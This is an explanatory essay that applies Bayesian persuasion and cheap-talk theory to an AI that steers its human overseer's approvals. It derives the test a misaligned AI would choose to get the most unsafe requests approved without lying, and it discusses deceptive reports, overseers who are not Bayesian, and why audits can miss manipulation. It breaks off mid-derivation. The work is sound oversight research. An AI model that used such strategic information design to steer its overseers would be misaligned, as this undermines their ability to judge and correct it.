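# Bayesian persuasion and cheap talk as models of how an informed AI could steer its overseers

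## What are sender and receiver models, and how do they describe an AI advising an overseer?

Sender and receiver models are the part of game theory that deals with advice. The sender knows something that bears on a decision, and the receiver makes the decision after hearing from the sender. Their interests may differ, and the receiver usually knows this. Economists have studied such situations since the early 1980s, with senders such as brokers recommending shares, sellers describing their goods, lobbyists briefing politicians and prosecutors addressing judges. More recently, some researchers have modeled an AI system as the sender and the person who relies on it or supervises it as the receiver.

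In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) asks why a receiver would listen to a sender who is openly trying to change the receiver's mind. If the sender always wants the same decision and can say anything without penalty, a sensible receiver has little reason to listen. The receiver needs some other reason to give the sender's words weight. The sender may have committed beforehand to how it will report, the receiver may be able to check what the sender says, or the two may want partly the same thing.

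### The approval case

In these models, the *state* is the unknown fact that matters to the decision. The receiver starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible state before hearing from the sender, and updates it to a *posterior* after hearing a message. A *signal* is a rule that sets how likely each message is in each state, rather than a single message.

Some AI agents must ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one, the programming agent Claude Code, which asks the user for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic has since made a more autonomous mode the default on several plans.

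In the *approval case*, an AI sends a request to a human overseer. The request is either safe or unsafe, and the AI knows which. The overseer knows only that 30% of such requests are safe, so the overseer's prior probability of safety is 0.3. The overseer approves if the probability of safety is at least 0.5, the *approval threshold*, and otherwise refuses. The AI wants approval whether or not the request is safe. Without more information, the overseer always refuses. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers for a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

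A threshold of 0.5 suits an overseer for whom the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, also allow one mistake to be worse than the other. In the approval case, a wrongful approval carries a loss of *q* and a wrongful refusal carries a loss of 1 − *q*. If the request is safe with probability *p*, the expected loss is *q*(1 − *p*) from approving and (1 − *q*)*p* from refusing. Approving is at least as good whenever *p* is at least *q*, so *q* is the threshold. An overseer who minds a wrongful approval nine times as much as a wrongful refusal has a threshold of 0.9.

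A prior of 0.3 is low for everyday work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, most of them probably for safe and routine commands. When the prior is already above the threshold, an AI that wants approval doesn't need to persuade anyone. The approval case concerns requests that a careful person would turn down unless they learned more.

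Now suppose the AI puts the request through a test and shows the overseer the result. Both of them know how the test behaves: it passes 90% of safe requests and 20% of unsafe ones. That pair of percentages is a signal. Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability on new evidence, is easiest to follow with a hundred requests. Thirty are safe, and 27 of these pass. Seventy are unsafe, and 14 of these pass. So 41 requests pass, 27 of them safe, and the posterior after a pass is

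P(safe | pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

After a fail it is 3/59, or about 0.05. The overseer therefore approves after a pass and refuses after a fail.

The two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior (0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05 ≈ 0.30). Kamenica and Gentzkow call this property Bayes plausibility, and it holds for every signal that a rational receiver understands. Little's intuition is that a receiver who expected to become more confident, on average, should have raised the prior before hearing anything.

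### Equilibrium

Theorists predict behaviour in these games by looking for an equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what it correctly expects of the other. The sender picks its best message in every state, knowing how the receiver will react. The receiver picks its best action after every message, using Bayes' rule to form beliefs from how the sender actually chooses messages.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) discusses an example from finance. Analysts at brokerage firms tend to inflate their ratings of companies with which the firm does underwriting business. Investors who expect this discount the ratings. If an analyst then gave an accurate rating, these investors would undervalue the company, because they would discount that rating too. So analysts inflate their ratings, but the investors are not systematically fooled.

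A cheap talk game can have more than one equilibrium. There is always one, which economists call babbling, in which the sender's words carry no information and the receiver ignores them (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT).

### Three families of model

Grossman and Milgrom each published work on verifiable disclosure in 1981, Crawford and Sobel introduced the standard model of cheap talk in 1982, and Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion in its present form in 2011. These three kinds of model differ in whether the sender can bind itself in advance to a way of reporting, which economists call commitment, and in whether the receiver can check what the sender says.

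| Family | Can the sender bind itself in advance? | Can the receiver check its statements? | What "not lying" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | No | Very little: words mean only what the receiver infers from them |
| Verifiable disclosure | No | Yes | Every statement is true, but it may be partial, and the sender may stay silent |
| Bayesian persuasion | Yes | Makes no difference in theory once the sender is bound | The sender always reports the result of its chosen test truthfully |

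Fréchette and colleagues fit all three into one game. The sender publicly announces a reporting rule, then learns the state and gets a private chance to change the rule. The message comes from the announced rule with some fixed probability, and otherwise from the revised one. The sender has full commitment when that probability is 1 and none when it is 0. In one version of the game the sender can misreport freely, and in the other it can only conceal information.

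Many real situations fall between the rows of the table, such as when a sender keeps to its announced rule most of the time. Kartik treats cheap talk and disclosure as the ends of a scale, where lying carries no penalty in cheap talk and a prohibitive one in disclosure.

### What counts as not lying

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie by the accepted meaning of words, regardless of how the receiver reacts or whether the sender intends to mislead. Each message stands for a set of states. A message is true if that set contains the true state, and a lie if it doesn't. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state.

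This definition applies directly in disclosure games. An AI that has found three faults in a program can say that it found at least one, which is true but omits the other two. It can also say nothing, but it cannot say that it found none.

In cheap talk, whether the sender lies is a poor guide to how much the receiver learns. Suppose an AI and its overseer both use "safe" to mean unsafe and "unsafe" to mean safe. Every message would be a lie in Sobel's sense, but the overseer would make the same decisions as with honest words. Sobel proves that relabeling the messages can make the sender dishonest in any informative cheap-talk equilibrium. In Crawford and Sobel's version, relabeling can also make the sender truthful but vague, naming only a range that contains the state.

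Bayesian persuasion can be accurately described as either honest reporting or occasional lying, depending on what the sender's message means. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the outcome honestly, favourable or not. Little describes the same mathematics as a sender who commits to lying some of the time, calling the news good when it is bad. In the approval case, 14 of the 41 requests that pass the test are unsafe, so the message "this request is safe" would be false in those 14 cases, while "this request passed the test" would be true in all 41. The overseer's posterior probability that the request is safe is 0.66 either way, because the overseer knows the rule that determines which message the AI sends. Here, "without lying" means that the sender reports the test result truthfully, and the sender's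 advantage comes from having chosen the test.

Sobel distinguishes deception from lying. A message is deceptive if another available message would have brought the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. A pass on an unsafe request is deceptive by this definition, because the overseer then assigns a probability of 0.66 to the request being safe, compared with 0.05 after a fail. But an overseer who knows the test also knows how often this will happen, and is not deceived on average.

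### An AI in the sender's place

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies the persuasion model to AI. The AI sees the state of the world, a string of zeros and ones. The human knows the prior and the AI's signal, sees the message, and guesses each digit. The human wants to guess correctly, while the AI wants as many guesses of 1 as possible and may withhold or garble evidence to get them. With a single digit that has a 30% chance of being 1, the model is the same as the approval case, with a guess of 1 in place of approval. A longer string resembles a batch of requests that the overseer decides together.

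*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses cheap talk to model ordinary products in which a language model summarises a résumé, ranks search results or explains a legal clause, having seen material that the user has not. The state is a number between 0 and 1. The user's best action equals the state, and the AI's preferred action is higher by a fixed amount, the *bias*. If a product deserves a rating of 0.6 and the bias is 0.1, the AI prefers that the buyer act as if the rating were 0.7. The bias can represent a commercial aim, such as a sale or more time spent on a site, or a training objective that only partly tracks the user's welfare. In the approval case, by contrast, the AI and the overseer agree completely about safe requests and disagree completely about unsafe ones.

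The sender could also be the company behind the AI. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) mostly treat developers as the strategic parties, such as a drug company that sponsors a medical model and wants doctors to prescribe its products. They add that the sender could be an AI that accidentally acquired the wrong aims in training. They treat releasing a model with fixed weights as a form of commitment, whereas Hasani Balyani and colleagues hold that AI advisers cannot commit to a reporting policy that others can verify.

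These models can apply to an AI that has no wishes in the human sense, as long as its messages tend to favour one decision over another. The AI also need not know everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that one can define the state as the most informative finding the sender could produce, so "safe" means that the AI's best available check would clear the request. In the persuasion model, the AI can influence the overseer only through information, not through bribes or threats. The approval case also leaves out an AI that acts without permission.

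The approval case also makes assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the overseer is rational and applies Bayes' rule to a signal they fully understand. One reason to doubt this is the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic describes, in which repeated prompts lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Another assumption is that the AI and the overseer share a prior, which is less plausible when the AI has read vastly more than the overseer. Collina and colleagues relax a related assumption by letting the human have observations that the AI lacks.

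The overseer must also know the set of possible states. Someone who has never thought of a kind of failure has no prior for it, and Bayes' rule cannot supply one. Finally, the overseer is assumed to know what the AI wants. Sobel discusses a cheap-talk model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver cannot tell biased advisers from unbiased ones. In that model, there is more opportunity to deceive than if every adviser were biased.

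### Steering and harm

*Steering* is the average change in the receiver's choices compared with acting on the prior alone. Sobel calls a single message persuasive if it changes the receiver's action from the one they would take on the prior, while steering averages over all the messages a signal can produce. In the approval case, an overseer acting on the prior alone approves nothing, so steering is the share of requests the overseer approves.

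| What the overseer goes by | Approvals per 100 requests | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The prior alone | 0 | 70 |
| The test that passes 90% of safe and 20% of unsafe requests | 41 | 83 |
| An AI that always reveals the state | 30 | 100 |

A perfectly candid AI steers the overseer by 30 percentage points and does no harm. With the test, the AI steers the overseer by 41 points, and whether this harms the overseer depends on the comparison. Yachbes and Tardos compare the human's results with those from the prior alone, and by that standard the overseer makes 13 more correct decisions per hundred requests. Sobel compares each message with the others the sender might have sent, and calls it damaging if one of them would have led to a better decision. By that standard the test does damage in 17 of every hundred requests, because the overseer approves 14 unsafe ones and refuses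 3 safe ones. Only the 14 approvals benefit the AI, which would do better with a test that never failed a safe request.

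## How far can a sender who never lies move a rational receiver?

Kamenica and Gentzkow used the example of a prosecutor and a judge to work out the best test for a sender in the AI's position. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor gains 1 from every conviction and chooses which investigation to run, and the judge knows the choice.

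If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquits everyone. If it reveals everything, the judge convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions from an investigation that reveals only part of the truth.

Suppose the investigation ends in one of two findings, "guilty" or "innocent". Let *g* be the probability that a guilty defendant gets the finding "guilty", and *i* the probability that an innocent one does. By Bayes' rule,

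P(guilty | finding "guilty") = 0.3*g* / (0.3*g* + 0.7*i*).

The judge convicts on this finding if the result is at least 0.5, which requires 0.3*g* to be at least 0.7*i*. The conviction rate is then 0.3*g* + 0.7*i*. Raising *g* to 1 increases the conviction rate and makes the finding more credible, so the prosecutor does that first. The prosecutor then raises *i* to 3/7, the highest value at which the judge still convicts, because 0.7*i* then equals 0.3. The conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

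Out of a hundred defendants, the investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60 flagged defendants, half of whom are guilty, and frees the other 40, who are certainly innocent. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, but still does best by convicting 60%.

In the approval case, the AI picks a test that passes every safe request and 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones. The test might be a suite of software checks that never rejects sound code but misses many dangerous changes. The AI reports each result accurately, and the overseer approves 60 of every 100 requests, compared with 30 if the AI were fully candid and none if the overseer had no information. The test from the previous section, which passed 90% of safe requests and 20% of unsafe ones, led to only 41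 approvals. It failed three safe requests, which didn't benefit the AI, and a pass raised the overseer's probability that a request was safe to 0.66, higher than approval required. Passing those three requests would raise the total to 44, and also passing 16 more unsafe ones would raise it to 60.

The AI can do this without knowing which requests are safe. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, point out that the sender only needs a procedure whose results depend on the state. For example, a doctor can choose a diagnostic test with a given accuracy without knowing the patient's condition.

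### Choosing beliefs instead of tests

There are endlessly many possible tests, so searching through them one by one is hopeless. Kamenica and Gentzkow search through the beliefs that tests can produce. Bayes plausibility requires the receiver's posteriors to average to the prior. They prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction: for any collection of posteriors with the right average, some signal produces exactly that collection. The recipe is

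P(message | state) = P(state | message) × P(message) / P(state).

Suppose the AI wants the overseer's posterior to be either 0 or 0.5. If 0.5 occurs with probability *w*, then 0.5*w* must equal the prior, 0.3, so *w* is 0.6. The recipe gives a pass rate of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for safe requests and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for unsafe ones, which is the same test as before. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, credit this result, the splitting lemma, to Aumann, Maschler and Stearns, who studied repeated games in which one player knows more than the other.

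The AI can't change the overseer's average confidence, but it has a lot of control over how that confidence varies from one request to the next. The overseer approves a request only if confidence crosses a threshold, so the AI can win more approvals by raising confidence just past the threshold on as many requests as possible and letting it fall on the rest.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender can limit itself to recommending actions, so long as the receiver always wants to follow the recommendation, a requirement Bergemann and Morris call obedience. Suppose a dozen of an AI's possible reports lead the overseer to approve. Each leaves the probability of safety at 0.5 or more. An overseer who knew only that one of the dozen had arrived would hold an average of those probabilities, which is also at least 0.5. The AI could therefore replace all twelve with the word "approve" and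 get the same decisions. In their online appendix, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an optimal signal never needs more messages than there are actions or states, whichever is fewer.

If a rational overseer can only approve or refuse, an AI can therefore steer them as far with a one-word verdict from a test of known accuracy as with a long explanation. Leaving out detail can even help the sender. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of a school that may improve its students' job outcomes by issuing only coarse grades, even if employers fully understand the grading.

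### The concave closure

A graph shows which signal is best. The horizontal axis is the overseer's posterior probability of safety, and the vertical axis is the AI's expected payoff when the overseer acts on that posterior. If an approval is worth 1 to the AI and a refusal 0, the graph is a single step, at 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and at 1 from 0.5 upward.

A test with two possible results takes the overseer to one of two points on this graph. The posteriors average to the prior of 0.3, so the AI's expected payoff is the height at 0.3 of the straight line between those points.

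- Full disclosure takes the overseer to 0 or 1. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a height of 0.3 above the prior.
- The test with pass rates of 90% and 20% takes the overseer to about 0.05 or 0.66. The line from (0.05, 0) to (0.66, 1) has a height of 0.41.
- The best test takes the overseer to 0 or 0.5. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has a height of 0.6, and no line between two points of the graph passes higher above the prior.

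If we repeat this for every possible prior, the highest points form a roof over the graph, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call the concave closure. It is the lowest curve that never drops below the graph or below a straight line between two of its own points. In the approval case, the roof rises in a straight line from 0 at a prior of 0 to 1 at a prior of 0.5, and is flat from there on. Kamenica and Gentzkow's main theorem is that the sender's best payoff equals the height of the roof at the prior, so the sender gains from persuasion exactly when the roof is higher than the graph there.

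*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) gives a way to check that a signal is optimal. If a straight line never drops below the payoff graph, the sender can get no more than the line's height at the prior. In the approval case, one such line has a height of twice the posterior probability that the request is safe. The paper interprets the line's heights at the two ends as prices of the states, which here are 2 for a safe request and 0 for an unsafe one. A safe request is worth two approvals to the AI because it is approved itself and allows one unsafe request to be approved too. If 30 out of 100 requests are safe, no signal can win more than 60 approvals.

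The shape of the graph also determines how much the sender reveals. Suppose the overseer sets the AI's level of access, on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to the probability that the AI's plan is safe. With no further information, the overseer grants 0.3. With full disclosure, the overseer grants 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest.

If the AI's payoff is the square of its access, full disclosure gives it 0.3 on average and silence only 0.09. This payoff is convex, meaning that its graph lies below every line between two of its points. The highest such line joins the two ends of the graph and gives the average payoff from full disclosure, so the AI does best by disclosing everything. If the payoff is the square root of access, silence gives the AI about 0.55 and full disclosure 0.3. This payoff is concave, so every such line lies below the graph, and revealing any information would lower the AI's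 average payoff. An AI will therefore disclose everything if full access is worth far more than twice as much to it as half access, and stay silent if it gets most of its benefit from a little access. If the payoff is proportional to access, every signal gives the same average payoff.

The step in the approval case is neither convex nor concave, so the best test reveals only some of the truth. Dworczak and Kolotilin state that full disclosure is optimal exactly when the line joining the payoffs under certainty never drops below the payoff graph. In the approval case, at a posterior of 0.5, the line is at 0.5 and the graph is already at 1, so full disclosure is not optimal.

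Drawing the graph becomes impractical with more than three states. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the sender's payoff depends only on the expected value of the state, such as the average severity of a fault, a graph of the payoff against that value still reveals whether the sender can gain. However, the graph's roof may overstate the gain. In one of their examples, the state is −1, 0 or 1, and the sender's payoff is the square of its expected value. The roof is at 1 everywhere, but the sender reaches it only if the receiver always ends up certain that the state is −1 or certain that it is 1. No signal can do this to a rational receiver when the state is sometimes 0, so the sender's payoff is below 1. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) characterises the distributions of expected values that a signal can produce.

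### When can the sender gain?

Kamenica and Gentzkow also give two conditions that don't require a graph and that together guarantee the sender can gain. First, there must be information that the sender would share. This means that, for some belief, a sender who privately held it would prefer the receiver to act on it rather than on the prior. Without such information, the sender cannot gain. Second, the receiver must prefer the default action by some margin, so that a slight change in belief doesn't alter the decision. If the receiver has a finite list of actions, this condition fails only when the prior leaves the receiver exactly undecided.

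Both conditions hold in the approval case. The AI would gladly share a finding that a request is safe, and an overseer who puts the probability of safety at 0.3 is well short of approving. Suppose a test lowers that probability to 0.25 nine times in ten and raises it to 0.75 once in ten. The bad news doesn't hurt the AI, because the overseer was going to refuse anyway, and the good news gets the request approved. If the prior were 0.6, the overseer would approve everything by default. The AI would then have nothing it wanted to share and would do best to stay silent.

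### How to recognise an optimal signal

Under the AI's best test, every request the overseer refuses is unsafe. If some safe requests failed, the AI could pass them instead, which would win more approvals and make a pass more credible. When the overseer approves, the probability that the request is safe is exactly 0.5, which makes approving and refusing equally good. If that probability were 0.6, the AI could pass more unsafe requests and still win approval.

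Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two properties of optimal signals hold widely. First, if the signal leads the receiver to take the action that the sender likes least whatever the state, the receiver is certain that this action is right. Second, if the signal leaves the receiver uncertain of the state, the receiver is indifferent between two actions, except in contrived cases that a tiny change in the sender's preferences would remove. The second property can also fail when the receiver has private information. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them, which makes his advice to the others more credible, ideally by just enough that they buy.

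If an auditor later learned the truth about every request in the approval case, they would find that the overseer had never refused a safe request, but that half of the approved requests were unsafe. A record with no safe requests refused is therefore poor evidence that an AI is candid, because the best test for a manipulative AI produces the same record.

The 60% figure assumes that the overseer approves when its posterior is exactly 0.5, where it is indifferent. The AI can avoid relying on this assumption by passing 42% of unsafe requests instead of 42.9%, which raises the posterior after a pass to about 0.505 and lowers approvals only to 59.4%. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that in almost every model with finitely many states and actions, the sender can come as close as it likes to its best payoff without relying on the receiver to break ties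 in its favor. This holds whenever each action the receiver might take is the single best action at some belief.

In their counterexample, a judge can sentence a murderer to life in prison or to death and regards the two sentences as equivalent. The prosecutor considers the death penalty immoral, and so gains 1 from a life sentence and loses 1 from a death sentence. No evidence can make this judge strictly prefer prison to death. At a prior of 0.25, the investigation that looks best gives the prosecutor 0.5 if the judge settles ties the prosecutor's way and −0.5 if the judge settles them the other way. In the second case, the prosecutor does best to reveal nothing.

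Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, in models with finitely many states and actions, a sender who is slightly unsure of the receiver's preferences can still get close to its best payoff if and only if it could do so when the receiver breaks ties against it. The approval case meets this condition. An AI that knew only that the threshold was between 0.5 and 0.51 could aim for 0.51 and still win approval 58.8% of the time.

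### The highest possible approval rate

The same reasoning gives a formula for any prior and threshold. Let *p* be the prior probability of safety, *t* the approval threshold and *A* the share of requests that the overseer approves. Every message that leads to approval leaves the probability of safety at *t* or more, so at least a fraction *t* of the approved requests are safe. Safe approved requests therefore make up at least *tA* of all requests. They can't exceed *p*, the share of requests that are safe. So *tA* ≤ *p*, and

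highest approval rate = *p* / *t*, or 1 if that is smaller.

When *p* is below *t*, the AI reaches this rate by passing every safe request and passing unsafe ones with probability *p*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *p*)). When *t* is one half, the highest rate is 2*p* and the AI passes unsafe requests with probability *p*/(1 − *p*). Yachbes and Tardos found the same values in their model of an AI and a human guesser.

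If a wrongful approval is *c* times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*). With a prior of 0.3, the formula gives:

| Approval threshold | Cost of a wrongful approval, relative to a wrongful refusal | Share of unsafe requests that pass | Highest approval rate | Unsafe approvals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 42.9% | 60% | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.8% | 33.3% | 3.3 |
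| 0.99 | 99 | 0.43% | 30.3% | 0.3 |

If the overseer minds a wrongful approval *c* times as much as a wrongful refusal, the highest approval rate the AI can obtain is *p* + *p*/*c*, as long as this is no more than 1. A candid AI would obtain *p*. Choosing the test strategically adds *p*/*c*, because the overseer will tolerate up to 1/*c* unsafe approvals for each safe one. When *c* is 99, the overseer will approve at most one unsafe request for every 99 safe ones.

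Bergemann and Morris give a similar example in which a government wants a firm to invest. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability. The firm gains *x*, which is less than 1, by investing in good conditions and loses 1 by investing in bad ones. The government does best by recommending investment whenever conditions are good, and with probability *x* when they are bad. If *x* is 0.55, the firm invests only when it believes the probability of good conditions is at least 1/1.55, or about 0.645. The government can then get it to invest 77.5% of the time, which is 0.5 divided by that threshold.

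The limit *p*/*t* depends only on how common safe requests are and how cautious the overseer is, not on the AI's intelligence. A more capable AI may be better at finding the optimal test, but it cannot exceed this limit with an overseer who understands that test.

The highest approval rate a sender can achieve depends as much on the prior as on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it is 20% when 10% of requests are safe and 90% when 45% are safe. The sender can therefore steer the overseer most on requests that the overseer would only narrowly reject without the sender's information.

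If the overseer decides on many requests together, a message about one may reveal something about the others. Yachbes and Tardos show that the AI can still reach the limit on every request if the requests are independent. If they are related, the AI may fall short, but Yachbes and Tardos construct a signal that does fairly well in every case. Applied to a batch of requests, the signal pairs the true list of safe requests with a second list drawn at random from the prior. The AI truthfully states that one of the two lists is correct, without saying which. The overseer gives each list a 0.5 probability of being correct, and so approves every request that is safe on at least one of them. If each request has a prior of 0.3, the average approval rate is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

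### Finer choices

So far the overseer could only approve or refuse. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the sender's gain may become arbitrarily small as the receiver's set of actions grows. To see how this can happen, suppose the overseer can grant partial access, the AI's payoff is proportional to the access it gets, and the prior is still 0.3. The right level is full access if the AI's plan is safe and none if it is unsafe. The overseer's loss is the square of the distance from the right level. Such an overseer picks the available level closest to the probability of safety. The concave closure then gives the following limits:

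| Levels of access available | Access granted on the prior alone | Highest average access the AI can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| None or full | 0% | 60% |
| None, half or full | 50% | 55% |
| Steps of 10% | 30% | 35% |
| Steps of 1% | 30% | 30.5% |
| Any level | 30% | 30% |

The AI gains here by raising the overseer's belief just far enough that the overseer grants the next level of access. With finer levels, each step up gains the AI less access. When the overseer can choose any level, average access equals the average posterior, which Bayes' rule fixes at 0.3. Adding a single intermediate level reduces the most the AI can gain over the prior alone from 60 percentage points to 5, although with that level available the overseer would grant half access without any information.

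This remedy requires the AI's payoff to be proportional to its access. If the payoff were the square of its access, the AI would still gain from informing an overseer who could choose any level, but it would do so by disclosing everything it knows. Some decisions, such as whether to delete a database, also have no useful middle level.

### Could the sender do better by lying?

The 60% limit in the approval case also applies to an AI that is free to lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for a large class of communication games in which the sender privately observes some information and chooses a message. Sending the message may reduce the sender's payoff by an amount that depends on both the message and the information. The class includes cheap talk, verifiable disclosure, Kartik's model, in which lying carries a penalty, and Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers can signal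 their ability by studying because studying is easier for them.

The proof converts any equilibrium of any such game into an honest signal that does equally well for the sender. It groups the messages by the action they lead the receiver to take, then replaces them with a test whose result is the name of that action. In each state, the test gives each result as often as the original messages led to that action. The action was the receiver's best response to every message in its group, so it is also the best response to the test result. The receiver therefore acts as before, although the sender now reports honestly. This means the sender's best honest signal is at least as good for the sender as any equilibrium in which it lies, exaggerates or conceals.

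In this model, lying has no advantage over choosing the right test, because a rational receiver expects the lies and discounts them. However, the AI must be able to commit to its test, and a sender that can't may get much less than the limit.

The limit also depends on the overseer interpreting every message correctly, given how the AI chooses its messages. If the AI always claimed that a request was safe, an overseer who took its claims at face value would approve all hundred requests. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in practice, the receivers may not be fully rational.

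## Does the overseer gain anything from a misaligned adviser?

An AI can steer its overseer without harming them. In the approval case, the AI's best test raises approvals from 0 to 60 per 100 requests, but the overseer makes the same number of correct decisions as with no advice.

| What the overseer goes by | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
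| The prior alone | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The AI's best test | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| An AI that always reveals the state | 30 | 0 | 100 |

With full information, the overseer would make 30 more correct decisions per hundred, but the test adds none. It replaces 30 wrongful refusals with 30 wrongful approvals, which this overseer considers equally bad. Someone who is harmed by unsafe actions and gains nothing from safe ones would consider the wrongful approvals worse.

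### Why information can't hurt a rational receiver on average

The overseer can always ignore the test and refuse everything, so knowing the result can't leave them worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

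The proof compares choosing the best action after each test result with choosing one action for all results. If 30 of 100 requests are safe, and the test passes 90% of safe requests and 20% of unsafe ones, then 41 requests pass and 59 fail. Of the 41 that pass, approving is right for 27 and refusing for 14. Of the 59 that fail, approving is right for 3 and refusing for 56. An overseer who picks the better action after each result is right 27 + 56 = 83 times, while one who always refuses is right 14 + 56 = 70 times. Picking the better action after each result can never give a lower total than using one action throughout, because it is right at least as often for every result.

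The overseer does equally well with and without the test only if one action is best, or tied for best, after every result. Under the AI's best test, refusing is such an action. Of the 60 requests that pass, 30 should be approved and 30 refused, so the two actions tie, and all 40 that fail should be refused. The overseer could therefore do just as well by refusing everything.

A more cautious overseer gains nothing either, although their record looks better. With a threshold of 0.9, the AI's best test leads to 3.3 wrongful approvals per hundred requests and no wrongful refusals, so the overseer is right about 97% of the time. But this overseer considers a wrongful approval nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so the 3.3 wrongful approvals are as bad for them as the 30 wrongful refusals they replace.

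Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, proves that the receiver gains nothing whenever there are two possible actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state. Restricting what the sender can find out doesn't change this. *Information Bargaining* (2025) likens persuasion to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or reject. For an overseer, rejecting means ignoring the AI, so the AI only has to offer them as much as they'd get by ignoring it.

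The result is different if the AI and the overseer agree about some of the bad requests. One of Ichihashi's examples, applied here to approvals, has three equally likely states. The overseer gains 1 from approving in the first state and loses 1 in the other two. The AI gains 1 from approval in the first two states and loses 1 in the third. A fully informed AI recommends approval in the first two states, which gives the overseer an average payoff of 0, the same as refusing everything. If the AI can find out only whether the first state holds, it expects to gain nothing from approval in the other two, so it recommends approval only in the first. The overseer's average payoff then rises to 1/3.

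### What the guarantee assumes

Good's proof requires the overseer to know how likely each message is in each state. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) show in *Friend or Foe* what can happen without this knowledge. In their example, 40% of patients need a treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't, and not treating is worth 0. Without advice, the decision-maker treats nobody. An AI then reports what share of patients need the treatment in each of two groups, which make up 40% and 60% of all patients.

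Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A hostile AI can report that two-thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller one does. This agrees with the known total, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the decision-maker can't detect the lie. They treat the whole larger group, and the average payoff is −0.6 per patient. Bayes' rule doesn't protect someone who takes a false report at face value. But *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to a receiver who is merely too cautious and moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior.

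Even honest advice can lead to worse decisions if it discourages people from checking for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a rational decision-maker who hears from an AI and can then investigate further at a cost. In the paper's medical example, a patient has a mild condition with probability 0.3, a severe one with probability 0.1, and otherwise a condition that treatment makes worse. Treatment is worth 1 in the mild case, 3 in the severe case and −3 when it makes the condition worse.

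Without the AI, the doctor investigates and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average. The investigation costs 0.244, leaving a net payoff of 0.120. Suppose an AI instead truthfully reports whether the condition is severe. The doctor treats if it is. Otherwise, the harmful case is twice as likely as the mild one, and the doctor neither treats nor investigates further. The decisions are now worth only 0.300 on average, about 17.6% less, and the patients bear that loss. The doctor's net payoff still rises to 0.300, because the doctor no longer investigates. Under some other measures of investigation cost, the net payoff can fall too.

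Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't worsen decisions in this way when there are only two states, as in the approval case. It could do so when requests can be unsafe in several ways and the overseer's own checks would have distinguished between those ways.

### A misaligned adviser that reveals everything

Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which a biased sender may hand the receiver the full value of its information. A lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician, who sets a policy *a* between 0 and 1. The best policy for society is ω, also between 0 and 1, and the politician's loss is (*a* − ω)². The lobbyist's ideal policy is

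αω + (1 − α)ω*,

where ω* is a fixed target above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the true optimum. The lobbyist's loss is the square of the distance between this ideal and the actual policy. An AI adviser would be in the same position if it recommended a computing budget for each job, and its preferred budget rose with the job's needs but also leaned towards some very large figure.

The politician does best to set the policy equal to the expected value of ω after seeing the study. Call this value *m*. Multiplying out the lobbyist's expected payoff gives

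(2α − 1)*m*² + 2(1 − α)²ω**m* − α²E[ω²] − (1 − α)²ω*².

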